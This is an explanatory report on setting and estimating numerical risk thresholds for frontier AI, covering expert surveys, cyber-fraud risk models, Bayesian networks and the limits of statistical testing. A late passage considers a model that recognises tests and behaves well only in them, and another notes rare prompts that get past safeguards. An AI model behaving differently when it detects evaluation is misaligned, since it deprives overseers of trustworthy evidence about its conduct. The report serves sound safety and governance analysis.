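The acceptable risk could be higher if AI lengthens lives, because extra years of life do not lose value as people get richer in the way that extra consumption does. Jones finds that if AI cuts mortality, for instance through medical advances, even quite cautious people could accept a large existential risk.

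### Figures proposed for AI

Hardly anyone has proposed and defended a numerical risk threshold for AI. Buhl and colleagues' ceiling of 1 in 10 million a year is only an illustration. Koessler and colleagues use a 0.01% increase in the chance that a malicious actor obtains a biological weapon only as an example of a risk a company might be accepting without saying so.

Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, used a much higher figure in 2026 while criticising an Anthropic risk report. He wrote that Anthropic had no path with more than a 10% chance of keeping the total existential risk it imposes below 2%, as a reasonable evaluator would judge that risk in advance. He used 2% to define "low" and did not say that it would be acceptable. If an existential catastrophe killed everyone, a 2% risk would mean 160 million expected deaths. Anthropic replied that it had meant only the alignment failures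 it had found in its Mythos Preview model, and it changed the wording.

*Upper Bounds on Tolerable Risk* argues that many people are too comfortable with extinction probabilities far above the limits that protect individual lives. The many limits it lists include regulators' targets for a large release of radioactivity, which range from 1 in 100,000 a year in the United States and Japan to 1 in 10 million in France and Russia. It argues that the tolerance for extinction should be considerably lower than for the collapse of a skyscraper, but does not give a figure for AI. It also raises the concern that regulators who demand tiny probabilities will get fake ones, "backed up by clever experiments".

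Two writers in Breakthrough Journal think extinction is the wrong standard. They regard many AI catastrophe scenarios as speculative, and they point out that a nuclear war started with AI's help would be unthinkable even if some people survived. Their second point is a good reason to set limits for smaller disasters too, but it would not justify dropping a limit on extinction. A developer could meet a limit on disasters with 1,000 deaths and still impose an unacceptable risk of a far larger one.

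The largest survey on the subject also contains no numerical risk threshold. For *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems*, Schuett, Choi and colleagues (2025) asked 166 experts from government, business, universities and civil society in autumn 2024 how far they agreed with 98 statements, on a scale from −2 to 2. The experts favoured each part of the British three-zone scheme: an upper line for unacceptable risk (1.25), a lower line for broadly acceptable risk (0.91) and an ALARP duty between the two (0.90). They also wanted different limits for different harms, such as deaths and economic damage (1.22).

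The experts had no clear favourite among the methods. Expert opinion, limits from other industries and cost-benefit analysis all scored about 0.6, while the risks people accept in daily life scored roughly zero. Schuett and colleagues caution that the experts were not asked whether thresholds were a good idea, which may have implied that they were. A separate public consultation had only 45 participants, too few to show what the public would accept.

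### Benefits, costs and uncertainty

A higher limit may be reasonable for a more beneficial technology, but only if people can agree which benefits count. For example, they would have to decide whether to count faster drug discovery, higher company profits and better surveillance, each of which benefits somebody. Koessler and colleagues think regulators should always consider benefits when they set a limit. Once the limit is set, regulators often don't accept benefits as a reason to exceed it. This prevents a company from responding to an alarming test by raising its estimate of the model's benefits to justify the risk.

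If high safeguard costs justify a looser risk limit, a company whose system is expensive to make safe is allowed to impose more risk. An upper limit that ignores costs avoids this, but society may sometimes have to give up a useful system because nobody can afford to make it safe enough.

Uncertainty can matter more than either. Suppose an assessor thinks there is a 90% chance that a model's yearly extinction risk is 1 in 10 million and a 10% chance that it is 1 in 1,000. The most likely value is below a limit of 1 in 2 million, but the average is about 1 in 10,000, which is 200 times the limit. A threshold therefore has to specify whether it applies to the most likely value or the average. The average is the better choice for an irreversible harm, because it accounts for the chance that the most likely value is badly wrong. Koessler and colleagues similarly recommend a larger safety margin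 for harms that are more serious and harder to reverse.

A limit also depends on how many dangers it covers. American regulators of rocket launches once had separate limits of 30 in a million each for debris, toxic release and blast. They replaced these with a single combined limit of 100 in a million, which left the total about the same. If five AI developers each posed three kinds of extinction risk, they would have to share a global limit of 1 in 2 million a year. Divided equally, that would allow each developer only 1 in 30 million a year for each kind of risk.

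### Absolute or marginal risk

Developers disagree about whether a limit should apply to the total risk or only to the risk that a new model adds, called marginal risk. Limiting marginal risk makes sense for dangers that existed before AI. Criminals attacked computers long before language models, for example, and a developer shouldn't be responsible for all cybercrime. Koessler and colleagues usually prefer marginal risk in such cases, but want developers to state it as an absolute increase, because a 5% rise in deaths from heart attacks means far more deaths than a 5% rise in deaths from sharks.

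The difficulty is choosing a baseline. Ziosi and colleagues found that AI developers variously compare their models with human performance, an earlier state of the world, their own previous model or a competitor's model. Small increases in risk can add up unnoticed when the baseline keeps moving, an effect the paper calls "boiling frog".

Competition makes limits on marginal risk less effective. Suppose two companies each have a model that would raise the yearly chance of a biological attack from 1% to 2%. Each expects the other to release its model next month, so each calculates that its own release adds almost no risk. Both release their models, and the risk doubles even though neither company has exceeded its limit.

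European transport regulators use a similar-looking comparison, which requires a new system to be at least as safe overall as the existing state of the art. The comparison works better for trains because a new train usually replaces an old one, whereas a new AI model often adds to the models already in use. Nobody can recall an AI model once its developer has released it for anyone to download.

The best argument for limiting marginal risk is that a single company cannot control the total. If it holds back a model while its rivals release equally dangerous ones, it may give up influence and revenue without making anyone safer. This is a reason for someone other than the companies to limit the total. A regulator could fix the baseline at a particular date, cap the total increase since then, and divide that increase among developers. For a danger that would not exist without AI, such as loss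 of control over a model, the baseline is close to zero, so limits on marginal risk and on total risk are nearly the same.

### Who should decide

Companies have most of the information about their models, but they profit from releasing them while other people bear much of the risk. Koessler and colleagues therefore think that regulators are the more legitimate choice to set risk limits, and that companies should do so only if regulators don't. Governments also have information that companies lack, including intelligence about terrorists and weaknesses in public defences.

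Experts surveyed by Schuett and colleagues strongly rejected limits set by companies alone (−1.43) and mildly rejected limits set by governments alone (−0.42). They preferred panels that include companies, governments, researchers, civil society and affected people (1.08). Conflicts of interest worried them more than almost anything else in the survey. Participants from outside the private sector tended to agree that companies should base capability thresholds on risk thresholds (0.70), while those from the private sector were neutral (−0.08).

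Jones's model suggests another reason to include more people in the decision. With a risk-aversion coefficient of 2 and growth of 10%, someone with half the average American's consumption would accept an extinction risk of up to 4% a year, while someone with twice the average would accept only 0.8%, because poorer people have more to gain from growth. But every country would share the risk of extinction, so a limit chosen by one rich country or a few wealthy executives might not suit anyone else.

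A common objection to setting any number is that the choice is political and experts have no special authority to make it. In 1980, the nuclear advisory committee treated setting safety criteria as mainly a social and political task, but still proposed numbers as a starting point for discussion. Koessler and colleagues reply that AI companies already make the choice whenever they decide to train or release a model, so refusing to name an acceptable risk leaves the decision with them.

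An outsider could sometimes work out part of the hidden number. Suppose a developer believes that a safeguard costing $1 billion a year would cut the yearly risk of extinction by 1 in a million, but declines to adopt it. The safeguard would prevent 8,000 expected deaths a year, so the developer is acting as if preventing a death were worth less than $125,000.

The reply shows that an implicit level of risk exists, but writing it down could still do harm. A company under pressure to meet a published limit has a reason to produce a low estimate, and a precise figure may make a weak estimate look scientific. The surveyed experts were evenly balanced on whether exceeding a risk threshold should automatically block a release, mainly because they did not trust current methods of estimating risk. A public body can settle the questions of value before those estimates improve. These include how much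 extra weight to give to extinction and how much society should spend to avert an expected death.

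## How is the risk from a frontier model turned into a number?

Assessors usually get the number from a risk model, by estimating each stage on a route to harm and combining the estimates. The arithmetic is simple, but good inputs are much harder to get, because most come from expert judgement, and experts who looked at the same test results have given very different estimates.

The methods for quantifying risk from frontier models come from several older fields. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) reviewed five research traditions and drew on a workshop with 22 experts in AI safety, cybersecurity, risk modelling and governance.

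| Tradition | What it offers | Difficulty with frontier AI |
|---|---|---|
| Probabilistic risk assessment, from nuclear power and aerospace | Breaks an accident into smaller events, each with a probability | Assumes that assessors can list the ways a system may fail |
| Analysis of catastrophic AI risk | Describes how misuse or loss of control could lead to disaster | Rarely gives probabilities |
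| Cybersecurity risk quantification | Estimates how often attacks happen, how often they succeed and what they cost | Assumes human attackers whose abilities change slowly |
| Bayesian networks | Show how one event changes the probability of another | Need many probabilities that nobody has measured |
| Red lines and intolerable risks | Name outcomes to prohibit outright, as treaties do for chemical weapons | Mostly use words or capabilities instead of probabilities |

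### A cyber-fraud example

Suppose criminals break into large companies and steal money through their payment systems. Twenty groups make ten attempts a year in total, 2% of attempts succeed, and each success costs $500 million. The expected loss is

10 attempts × 0.02 × $500 million = $100 million a year.

This is a long-run average. The chance of at least one success in a given year is about 18%, so in most years the criminals steal nothing.

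The 2% is hard to estimate directly, so the assessor splits an attack into stages. The percentages below are invented.

| Stage | Chance of success without AI | Chance of success with AI |
|---|---|---|
| Get into the company's network | 40% | 40% |
| Install working malware | 25% | 50% |
| Reach the payment system | 40% | 40% |
| Move the money out before anyone stops it | 50% | 50% |
| **Whole attack** | **2%** | **4%** |

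The assessor can multiply the percentages because each one assumes that the earlier stages succeeded. In this example AI helps only with malware, but it doubles the success rate of the whole attack. This raises the expected loss from $100 million to $200 million a year, so the marginal risk is $100 million a year. AI that improved every stage by a fifth would slightly more than double the success rate, although no single test result would look alarming. AI could also attract more groups, let each group attack more often, or help them steal more per attack.

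The chance of at least one success in a year rises from 18% to about a third, which is less than double, because some years would now have several successes. The same AI model can therefore meet a limit on expected loss but exceed a limit on the probability of an attack, or the reverse.

Assessors can take their inputs from records of past incidents, tests of the AI model, or experts. Records are patchy because criminals rarely publicise their failures and companies often hide their losses. If investigators know of two successful thefts but not whether criminals tried 20 times or 200, the success rate could be 10% or 1%. Tests measure what an AI model can do under controlled conditions, which differs from what criminals would achieve with it. Experts fill the gaps, but they need records and test results to base their judgement on.

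### How uncertain inputs change the answer

A single figure of $200 million doesn't show how uncertain the assessor may be. Suppose the best guesses with AI are still ten attempts, a 4% success rate and $500 million per success. The assessor thinks the true value of each input has a 90% chance of being within a factor of two of the best guess, and that each guess is as likely to be too high as too low.

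To combine these ranges, assessors often use Monte Carlo simulation. A computer picks a random value for each input from its range, multiplies them, and repeats this thousands of times. The spread of results shows how uncertain the total is. With inputs that follow a lognormal distribution, a common choice for quantities that multiply, the results are:

| Assumption | 90% range for expected yearly loss | Average |
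|---|---|---|
| The best guesses are exactly right | $200 million | $200 million |
| Each input may be wrong, independently of the others | $60 million to $660 million | $260 million |
| All three inputs are wrong in the same direction and to the same degree | $25 million to $1.6 billion | $445 million |

The average rises with uncertainty because doubling a $200 million loss adds $200 million, while halving it removes only $100 million. If the limit were $250 million, the best guess would be under the limit, but both other averages would be over it.

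Errors are often correlated, so the last row is less extreme than it may seem. An expert who underestimates how useful AI is to criminals will probably underestimate both the number of attacks and their success rate.

### From a risk threshold to a capability threshold

The same calculation also works backwards, from a limit on losses to a capability threshold. Suppose a regulator decides that AI may add no more than $50 million a year to the expected loss. The total can then rise to at most $150 million, which corresponds to a 3% success rate. If AI affects only the malware stage, success at that stage can rise from 25% to at most 37.5%. The capability threshold is the level of AI ability that would give criminals this much help.

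The regulator can also work out what safeguards a more capable model needs. A model that would double the success rate from 2% to 4% stays within the limit if safeguards deny its help in at least half of all attempts, since the average success rate is then at most 3%.

The developer still needs a test that shows when a model has reached the threshold. In *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation*, Murray, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) tried to connect scores on an existing test to the chance of success at the malware stage of an attack on a large American company. They used Cybench, a set of 40 hacking exercises that lists how long the fastest human team took to solve each one. In a two-hour online workshop, cybersecurity experts considered five exercises of increasing difficulty. For each, they estimated a criminal group's chance of creating and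 deploying malware with an AI model that could solve that exercise but nothing harder. The researchers gave them a starting estimate from professional forecasters of a 25% chance without AI.

The experts thought that the models then available, such as OpenAI's o1, would raise the chance to between 30% and 35%, and that a model that could solve the hardest exercises would raise it to between 40% and 65%. In the fraud example, these figures give an expected loss of $120 million to $140 million for the available models and $160 million to $260 million for the stronger one.

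The experts worked in two groups, and these ranges hide a sharp disagreement between them about what the exercises showed. Group A thought that an AI model that solves hard exercises would help many criminals a lot, because their technical skills are limited. Group B thought that real malware development is messier than an exercise, and that few criminals know how to use AI well. The table below averages each group's final answers for two of the exercises and puts them into the fraud example.

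| Hardest exercise the AI can solve | Group A: malware success | Group A: expected loss | Group B: malware success | Group B: expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Took the fastest human team 42 minutes | 42% | $170 million | 28% | $110 million |
| Took the fastest human team 244 minutes | 58% | $230 million | 33% | $130 million |

With a limit of $150 million, Group A would set the capability threshold at or below the 42-minute exercise, while Group B would not have reached the limit even at 244 minutes. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) proposes that thresholds be specific enough for different evaluators with the same resources to reach the same verdict. These two groups would have disagreed even with an exact limit and the same evidence.

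Only seven experts in the pilot answered every question, and the researchers dropped two of them for misreading what was asked. Because the exercises got steadily harder, some participants felt pushed to raise their estimate each time. Agreement within a group is also weak evidence of accuracy, since members saw each other's answers before giving their final ones.

Koessler and colleagues think a risk threshold should inform the choice of a capability threshold but not determine it. SaferAI, which ran the pilot, puts more weight on calculation. Its paper *Towards Quantitative AI Risk Management* points out that two people who disagree about a company's safeguards may disagree about the chance of a disaster, or about whether a chance of, say, 5% is acceptable. Without numbers, they may never find out which. This is a good reason to do the calculation even when the result is too uncertain to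 decide whether to release a model.

### Estimates for nine kinds of cyberattack

*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025), the largest published attempt, covers whole attacks. Its nine risk models range from phishing by amateurs to espionage by the most capable states. Each model multiplies the number of attackers, the attempts each attacker makes in a year, the probability of success and the damage per success. The researchers divided attacks into stages using MITRE ATT&CK, a widely used catalogue of hackers' methods, and took figures for a world without useful AI from past incidents, industry data and expert review.

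The researchers then estimated each input again for attackers with unrestricted access to AI of different abilities, measured by Cybench and by BountyBench, a set of 40 real software flaws. They asked 43 cybersecurity experts to help, and the nine who agreed covered only one scenario, ransomware attacks on smaller companies. It had ten inputs and five levels of AI ability for each, so an expert had to consider up to 50 cases. For each case, the expert gave a best guess, a low and a high value, and their confidence that the truth lay between those two values. The experts then discussed and revised their answers. Because this process takes weeks or months, the researchers also asked a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, to play five different cybersecurity experts, and they used its estimates for the results across all nine scenarios. One human expert checked these estimates for implausible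 values.

In seven of the nine scenarios, AI at the level of late 2025 raised the expected yearly loss. AI able to solve every benchmark task raised the losses considerably further. The increases came mainly from more attackers in some scenarios, and mainly from more successful or more damaging attacks in others.

In the other two scenarios, state espionage and ransomware against large companies, the estimated loss fell when attackers got AI. Part of the reason was that the simulated experts expected the tools of the time to mislead attackers or get in their way. Another part came from how they expressed uncertainty. The researchers calculated the average of a quantity such as damage as

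(lowest value + 4 × most likely value + highest value) / 6

Suppose the most likely damage is $100 million, with a range from $50 million to $1 billion. The average is about $240 million. If the simulated expert narrows the range to between $80 million and $120 million, the average drops to $100 million. The estimated risk more than halves, although the most likely damage is still $100 million. The simulated experts often narrowed ranges in this way.

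In the ransomware scenario, where human and simulated experts could be compared, the simulated probability estimates were within 6% of the human ones on average. The simulated estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, were up to 70% lower. Because these estimates are multiplied together, an assessor who halves the number of attackers, the attempts and the damage cuts the total to an eighth. The humans' estimate of how much AI increased the total risk was sometimes more than ten times the simulated one.

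The human experts did not agree closely with each other either, especially about quantities and about more capable AI. Murray and colleagues checked whether experts gave wider ranges when their answers were far from the group's average, as they should if they take other experts' disagreement seriously. On a scale where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relationship, individual experts scored between 0.08 and 0.8, with a mean of 0.38. One expert apparently overlooked the starting figure and gave an estimate a third of its size.

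Another weakness is that neither benchmark measures deception, even though AI at the level of late 2025 made the most difference to amateur phishing, which depends on deceiving people. The simulated experts had to infer an AI model's skill at writing convincing emails from its skill at hacking exercises.

Murray and colleagues call the results illustrative and advise against using the exact numbers for decisions. Their AI figures assume attackers have already bypassed any safeguards, so a developer would have to estimate the effect of its safeguards separately to get the residual risk. The models are also already old, since their "state of the art" could solve about 55% of Cybench and OpenAI's Astra has since met the company's Critical threshold for cybersecurity.

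### When stages depend on each other

Multiplying probabilities gives the wrong answer if the assessor treats connected stages as independent. Suppose an attack needs AI to write malware and then to hide it. Nobody knows whether a new AI model is strong or weak at this kind of work, and each is equally likely. A strong one succeeds 90% of the time at each task, and a weak one 10% of the time. The average for each task is 50%, so multiplying the averages gives 25%. The correct figure is

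(0.5 × 0.9 × 0.9) + (0.5 × 0.1 × 0.1) = 41%.

Jackson and colleagues say most current risk models assume their inputs are independent, although AI models that are good at one stage tend to be good at others. Measuring the connection between every pair of inputs quickly becomes impractical as inputs are added. Five inputs have ten pairs, and ten inputs have 45.

A Bayesian network can include the important connections. It is a diagram in which arrows run from causes to effects, and each event has a table of its probabilities given its causes. In the example above, arrows would run from "strong AI model" to both tasks. When a new test suggests that the AI model is strong, the network raises the probability of success at both.

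An earlier paper by Jackson and others, *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026), proposes using such networks to set risk thresholds. A network would include attackers' abilities and the strength of defences, and estimate the probability that an AI-enabled threat had crossed a threshold. Crossing it could trigger a pause in deployment or an audit. Jackson and others assume that near-term research will focus on small or medium-sized networks covering only a few of the most critical thresholds. The paper is a research proposal and contains no finished estimate of risk.

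Size is a constraint because an event's probability table doubles with each added yes-or-no cause, from eight entries for three causes to 1,024 for ten. A standard network also cannot contain loops, so it poorly represents a contest in which attackers and defenders respond to each other.

Jackson and colleagues compare this proposal with SaferAI's approach, which starts from particular attacks and estimates the damage from each. Both use Bayesian networks, so they differ less than this description suggests. SaferAI's version is better suited to finding which stage of an attack AI helps most. The threshold version is meant to show whether the overall danger has become unacceptable. The comparison is not independent, because Jackson and colleagues include developers of both approaches.

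### Which scenarios to include

Nuclear engineers have done this kind of analysis since the US Reactor Safety Study of 1975. They use event trees, which start from a fault such as a burst pipe and branch according to whether each safety system works. They also use fault trees, which start from an accident and work back through the combinations of failures that could cause it. Both require engineers to know the plant's parts and how they fail. A general-purpose AI model has no comparable parts list, and people keep finding new uses for it.

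Wisakanto and colleagues adapted the nuclear method for AI in 2025. As Jackson and colleagues describe it, assessors work through a structured list of the system's capabilities, knowledge, access to tools and possible areas of impact. They consider how both its strengths and its weaknesses could cause harm. They trace paths forwards from the system to possible harms and backwards from harms to the system, then put each risk into a band and record their assumptions. When evidence is thin, bands avoid the false precision of exact probabilities, but they are less useful for checking a precise limit. If a band runs from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100 and the limit is 1 in 1,000, the assessor cannot tell whether the system meets the limit.

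A risk model that leaves out scenarios will usually underestimate the total risk. Workshop participants said many current methods may give only a lower bound. If a few scenarios already add up to more than the limit, the AI model fails regardless of what is missing, provided the estimates are sound. But a sum below the limit doesn't show that the AI model passes, because the missing scenarios could push the total over the limit.

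### What the workshop did not settle

Participants broadly agreed that the field needs several risk models for different questions. Two models might produce different estimates of the yearly damage but rank the same safeguard as the one that would reduce it most. That would be enough for a company deciding where to spend money, but not for checking whether the risk is below a numerical limit.

Participants disagreed about how detailed a risk model should be. More detail can capture how an attack really works, but every added stage needs another number, and many of those numbers would be guesses. Some participants doubted that complex models were worth building with such poor data. There is also no consensus on which method, such as fault trees or Bayesian networks, suits each type of AI risk.

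Participants also disagreed about who should supply the estimates. Few specialists understand both AI and a field such as biological weapons. Skilled general forecasters might replace some of them, but participants were unsure whether such forecasters could judge highly technical questions. Experts simulated by a language model are cheap, and some participants wanted to test them further, while others distrusted them. One concern is that a language model would be helping to judge the danger of language models, and a more capable one might give biased answers.

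Participants did not agree on how often to update a risk model, though most thought a major change, such as a much more capable release or a new kind of attack, should trigger an update. Some wanted developers to build the basic risk models and outside evaluators to challenge those models.

### Comparison with real losses

Insurers can check a flood model against records of past floods. Jackson and colleagues say AI risk modelling has no equivalent check, because the catastrophes it is meant to predict have not happened and there are few good records of near misses. Expert agreement cannot replace such a check, since all the experts could be wrong in the same way.

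Cybercrime estimates offer the best chance of a check against real incidents, but the check would take years. In the fraud example, criminals would succeed about twice in ten years without AI and four times with it. Even if AI made no difference, there would be about a 14% chance of four or more successes in ten years, so four thefts would be weak evidence that it had. By then, both the AI models and the defences would have changed. Incident reports also differ widely in their estimates of damage and often do not record whether the attacker used AI. As more criminals use it, researchers will find it harder to work out what attacks would look like without it.

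Researchers can check parts of a risk model sooner. In an uplift study, they give some participants an AI model and compare their success at a task with that of people without it. If experts predicted that AI would double novices' success at one stage of an attack and a trial found an increase of only 10%, the assessor should revise that estimate. The trial would not show how many criminals would try the attack or how much damage they would do.

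An assessor can estimate the damage from a disaster separately from its probability. Carpenter points out in *We Don't Need to Wait for an AI Disaster* (2026) that the US government already requires insurers to price hypothetical terrorist attacks, and proposes the same exercise for the most severe AI risks. This could improve estimates of what a disaster would cost, but the assessor would still need to estimate how likely it was.

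## Can anyone show that a catastrophic risk is below a small number?

Nobody can currently show that a frontier model's yearly risk of causing a catastrophe is below 1 in a million. Testing would take far too long, and the analysis that assessors use instead has a much higher than 1-in-a-million chance of containing a serious mistake. Engineers faced both problems decades ago with aircraft software and nuclear reactors, and their experience helps show which weaker claims a developer could support.

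### How many clean tests a small number needs

Suppose a system fails each trial with the same probability *p*, and one trial does not affect another. The chance of no failures in *n* trials is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Testers usually rule out any value of *p* that would produce such a clean run less than 5% of the time. Setting (1 − *p*)ⁿ equal to 0.05 gives an upper bound of

*p* ≈ 3/*n*

After 3,000 trials without a failure, testers can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 1 in 1,000. Showing that the rate is below 1 in a million takes 3 million trials without a failure, or about 4.7 million trials if one fails. Showing that an aircraft meets the aviation limit of one catastrophic failure in a billion flight-hours would take 3 billion flight-hours without such a failure, or about 340,000 years.

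In 1993, the NASA researchers Butler and Finelli did a similar calculation in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* for a computer that is allowed to fail on only one in a billion ten-hour flights. A tester with one copy would wait an average of 1.14 million years for the first failure, and a tester with 10,000 copies would still wait 114 years. Butler and Finelli also considered whether testers could save time by fixing each bug as it appeared and extrapolating the improvement. For the six programs they examined, the last bug that had to be fixed would take between 45,000 and 680,000 years to appear.

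The waits are so long because testers find the common faults first. *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) cites data from some large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in roughly 5,000 years of running. The paper concluded that no method existed for confirming such extreme reliability in complex software. The international standard IEC 61508 highly recommends statistical testing for the most critical software, but *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* points out that another part of the standard warns that such tests can hardly demonstrate ultra-high reliability.

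People can have good reason to want a level of safety that nobody can demonstrate. Littlewood and Strigini, for example, did not think the aviation limit was unreasonable, because a large fleet flies many hours and each aircraft has many critical systems.

Cheaper computing has removed part of the obstacle. In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) noted that engineers could by then simulate very long tests, which made it more important that they could trust the test equipment and the marking of results. An AI developer could give a model 3 million prompts, but a person or another program would have to judge 3 million answers. If the judge notices only half of the dangerous ones, the upper bound on the rate of dangerous answers doubles.

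A test result also applies to one conversation, while a risk threshold usually covers a year. Suppose a model holds a billion conversations a year, and the developer wants the yearly chance that any of them leads to a catastrophe to stay below 1 in 1,000. Each conversation may carry a risk of at most 1 in a trillion. Testers would need 3 trillion trials without a failure, which is as many conversations as the model would hold in 3,000 years. They also cannot run trials that might end in a real catastrophe, so they can only count earlier steps, such as a dangerous answer, and use a risk model to estimate how likely those steps are to lead to one.

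### The chance that the analysis is wrong

Because testers cannot observe very small probabilities, assessors calculate them. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that such a calculation gives the probability of a disaster only if the argument behind it is sound. The underlying theory may be wrong, the model of the problem may leave something out, or somebody may have made a mistake in the arithmetic. The full probability is

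P(disaster) = P(sound) × P(disaster if sound) + P(flawed) × P(disaster if flawed)

Suppose an analysis puts a risk at 1 in a million. There is a 1% chance that the analysis is wrong, and in that case the risk is 1 in 1,000. The total is

(0.99 × 0.000001) + (0.01 × 0.001) ≈ 0.000011

or about 1.1 in 100,000, which is eleven times the stated figure. The table shows what happens when one of these inputs changes.

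| Stated risk | Chance the analysis is wrong | Risk if it is wrong | Total risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in a million | 1% | 1 in 1,000 | 11 in a million |
| 1 in a billion | 1% | 1 in 1,000 | 10 in a million |
| 1 in a million | 0.1% | 1 in 1,000 | 2 in a million |
| 1 in a million | 1% | 1 in 100,000 | 1.1 in a million |

In the second row, the stated risk is a thousand times smaller, but the total falls by only about 9%. A developer in this position would do better to have others look for mistakes or to reduce the harm a mistake would do.

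The Monte Carlo ranges that assessors attach to their estimates don't solve this problem, because they account for possible errors in the risk model's inputs but not in its structure.

Ord and colleagues used risk estimates for the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator near Geneva, as their test case. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) describes a talk from the same field in which the physicist Michelangelo Mangano spoke of probabilities below 1 in 10⁴⁰. A mistake somewhere in a long physical argument is far more likely than that.

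The weak point in the calculation is the estimate of the risk if the analysis is wrong. In that case the assessor has no sound argument to rely on, so the estimate is largely a guess, and a high guess can make almost any activity look unacceptable. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) discusses a related objection, that taking tiny probabilities seriously would mean banning nearly everything once somebody claims a large enough disaster. It replies that the probabilities people claim for AI disaster are far from tiny. That is a fair reply for AI as a whole, but a developer who claims a tiny risk for one model could still raise the objection.

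Aviation offers some evidence that faulty assumptions matter more than random failures. Bloomfield and Rushby, who have long worked on safety-critical computer systems, write in *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong* (2024) that they know of no accident in a modern aircraft caused by engineers failing to check the software properly against its safety requirements. They trace the failures to the requirements themselves. Before the two fatal crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX, for example, its engineers had not dealt with the danger of a fault in a single sensor.

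### Predicted and actual reactor accidents

Nuclear power is one of the few industries with a long enough record to compare such calculations with events. The US Reactor Safety Study of 1975 estimated the chance of a core melt at about 1 in 20,000 per reactor-year, meaning one reactor operating for one year. The world's power reactors have now operated for about 20,000 reactor-years, so about one core melt would be expected at that rate. Three major accidents have melted five cores: one at Three Mile Island in 1979, one at Chernobyl in 1986 and three at Fukushima Daiichi in 2011. That is about one for every 4,000 reactor-years.

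This is weaker evidence against the prediction than it appears. If the true rate were 1 accident in 20,000 reactor-years, there would still be about an 8% chance of three or more by now. Counting the five reactor meltdowns separately lowers the chance to under 1%, but one tsunami caused three of them. The 1975 study also examined only two American plants, and Chernobyl had a very different Soviet design. The United States has had one of the three accidents in fewer than 5,000 reactor-years. At the predicted rate, the chance of at least one accident in that time would be roughly one in five.

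Fukushima is a good example of the problem that Ord and colleagues describe. The plant's designers planned for a much smaller tsunami than the one that hit, so even a careful calculation of how often pumps and generators fail would have missed the main danger.

Calculated rates for newer reactors are often 1 in 100,000 per reactor-year or lower. Nobody can confirm these rates from experience. Even if no reactor had ever melted, 20,000 clean reactor-years would only show that the average rate was below about 1 in 7,000. Requirements have still become stricter. Littlewood and Strigini reported in 2011 that the protection system for a proposed British reactor was allowed at most one failure in a billion demands, a limit a hundred times stricter than the one for the Sizewell B plant 20 years earlier.

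### What makes AI harder

AI has no record like that of the reactors. Five years without an AI catastrophe would rule out only yearly risks above 45%, at 95% confidence. This bound assumes the risk stays constant, but developers keep releasing more capable models. AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, sees more uncertainty in frontier AI than in industries that already use safety cases, because AI lacks established theory and practice.

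Each new model also makes some of the old evidence obsolete. Littlewood and Strigini pointed out in 1993 that even a bug fix can introduce a new fault, with no limit on how much worse it might be. Engineers therefore need another long run without failures before they can trust the repaired program. A developer that replaces its model every few months may never collect a long record on any version.

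Adversaries make the risk harder to bound because they choose their inputs. Suppose one prompt in 10 million gets past a model's safeguards. A test with 3 million random prompts would miss it about three-quarters of the time. An attacker who finds it can use it every day and share it with others, so its rarity among ordinary prompts offers little protection. Testers also can't assume that similar prompts get similar answers. A bridge that holds ten tonnes will also hold nine, but software may fail on one combination of inputs and work on every neighbouring one.

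The 3/*n* rule assumes that a system behaves the same way in tests as in use, which may not be true of a model that recognises tests. Suppose a model recognises nine tests in ten and always behaves well in those. Then only 300,000 of 3 million clean trials are evidence of how it behaves in use, and the upper bound rises from 1 in a million to 1 in 100,000. If it recognises every test, the clean trials provide no evidence of how it behaves elsewhere. The testers may not know what share of the tests the model recognises.

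Engineers can make stronger claims about aircraft software than about a learned model because they know in detail how the software works. Bloomfield and Rushby say that nobody understands a learned model this well, so assessors have to treat it as a black box and rely on methods such as random testing and red-teaming, in which people try to provoke bad behaviour. These methods "deliver very low confidence". In their view, assessors lack a theory that connects what a test measures to what people want to know about the model in use.

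### Other ways to support a safety claim

A developer may be able to argue that a model cannot cause the harm. *Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) includes "total inability to cause a catastrophe" among its four types of safety argument. Bloomfield and Rushby give the example of a nuclear power reactor, which cannot explode like a nuclear bomb because its core does not contain enough fissile material. This is a much stronger argument than saying that the core has enough material but is very unlikely to form the wrong arrangement.

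Inability arguments are probably the best available for weaker models, since they don't require an estimate of how many people will attempt an attack, but they stop working as models improve. OpenAI could hardly make one about cyberattacks for Astra, which has met the company's Critical threshold. The evidence for inability is also less solid than a measurement of fissile material, because users may draw out capabilities that a model's testers missed. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) finds significant limitations in AI alignment specialists' research on safety cases, even where they draw explicitly on the experience of older industries.

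Safety margins help with some errors. If a developer aims for a tenth of the permitted risk, the actual risk can be ten times its estimate without exceeding the limit. But a margin hardly helps if the whole analysis is wrong, as the second row of the table above shows.

A second safeguard can help more if it works when the first argument fails. Suppose a developer has two separate arguments for safety, each with a 1% chance of being wrong, and disaster becomes likelier only if both are wrong. If the errors are independent, the chance that both are wrong is one in 10,000. In the earlier example, this would cut the total risk from 11 in a million to about 1.1 in a million.

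Independence is very hard to establish. Butler and Finelli found that experiments could not justify assuming that separately written versions of a program fail independently at these levels of reliability. Bloomfield and Rushby recommend backup systems and "guards" (simpler programs that check the main one as it runs), but warn against assuming that the parts fail independently. If two safety arguments for an AI model both rely on the model behaving in use as it did in tests, both would fail if it behaved differently.

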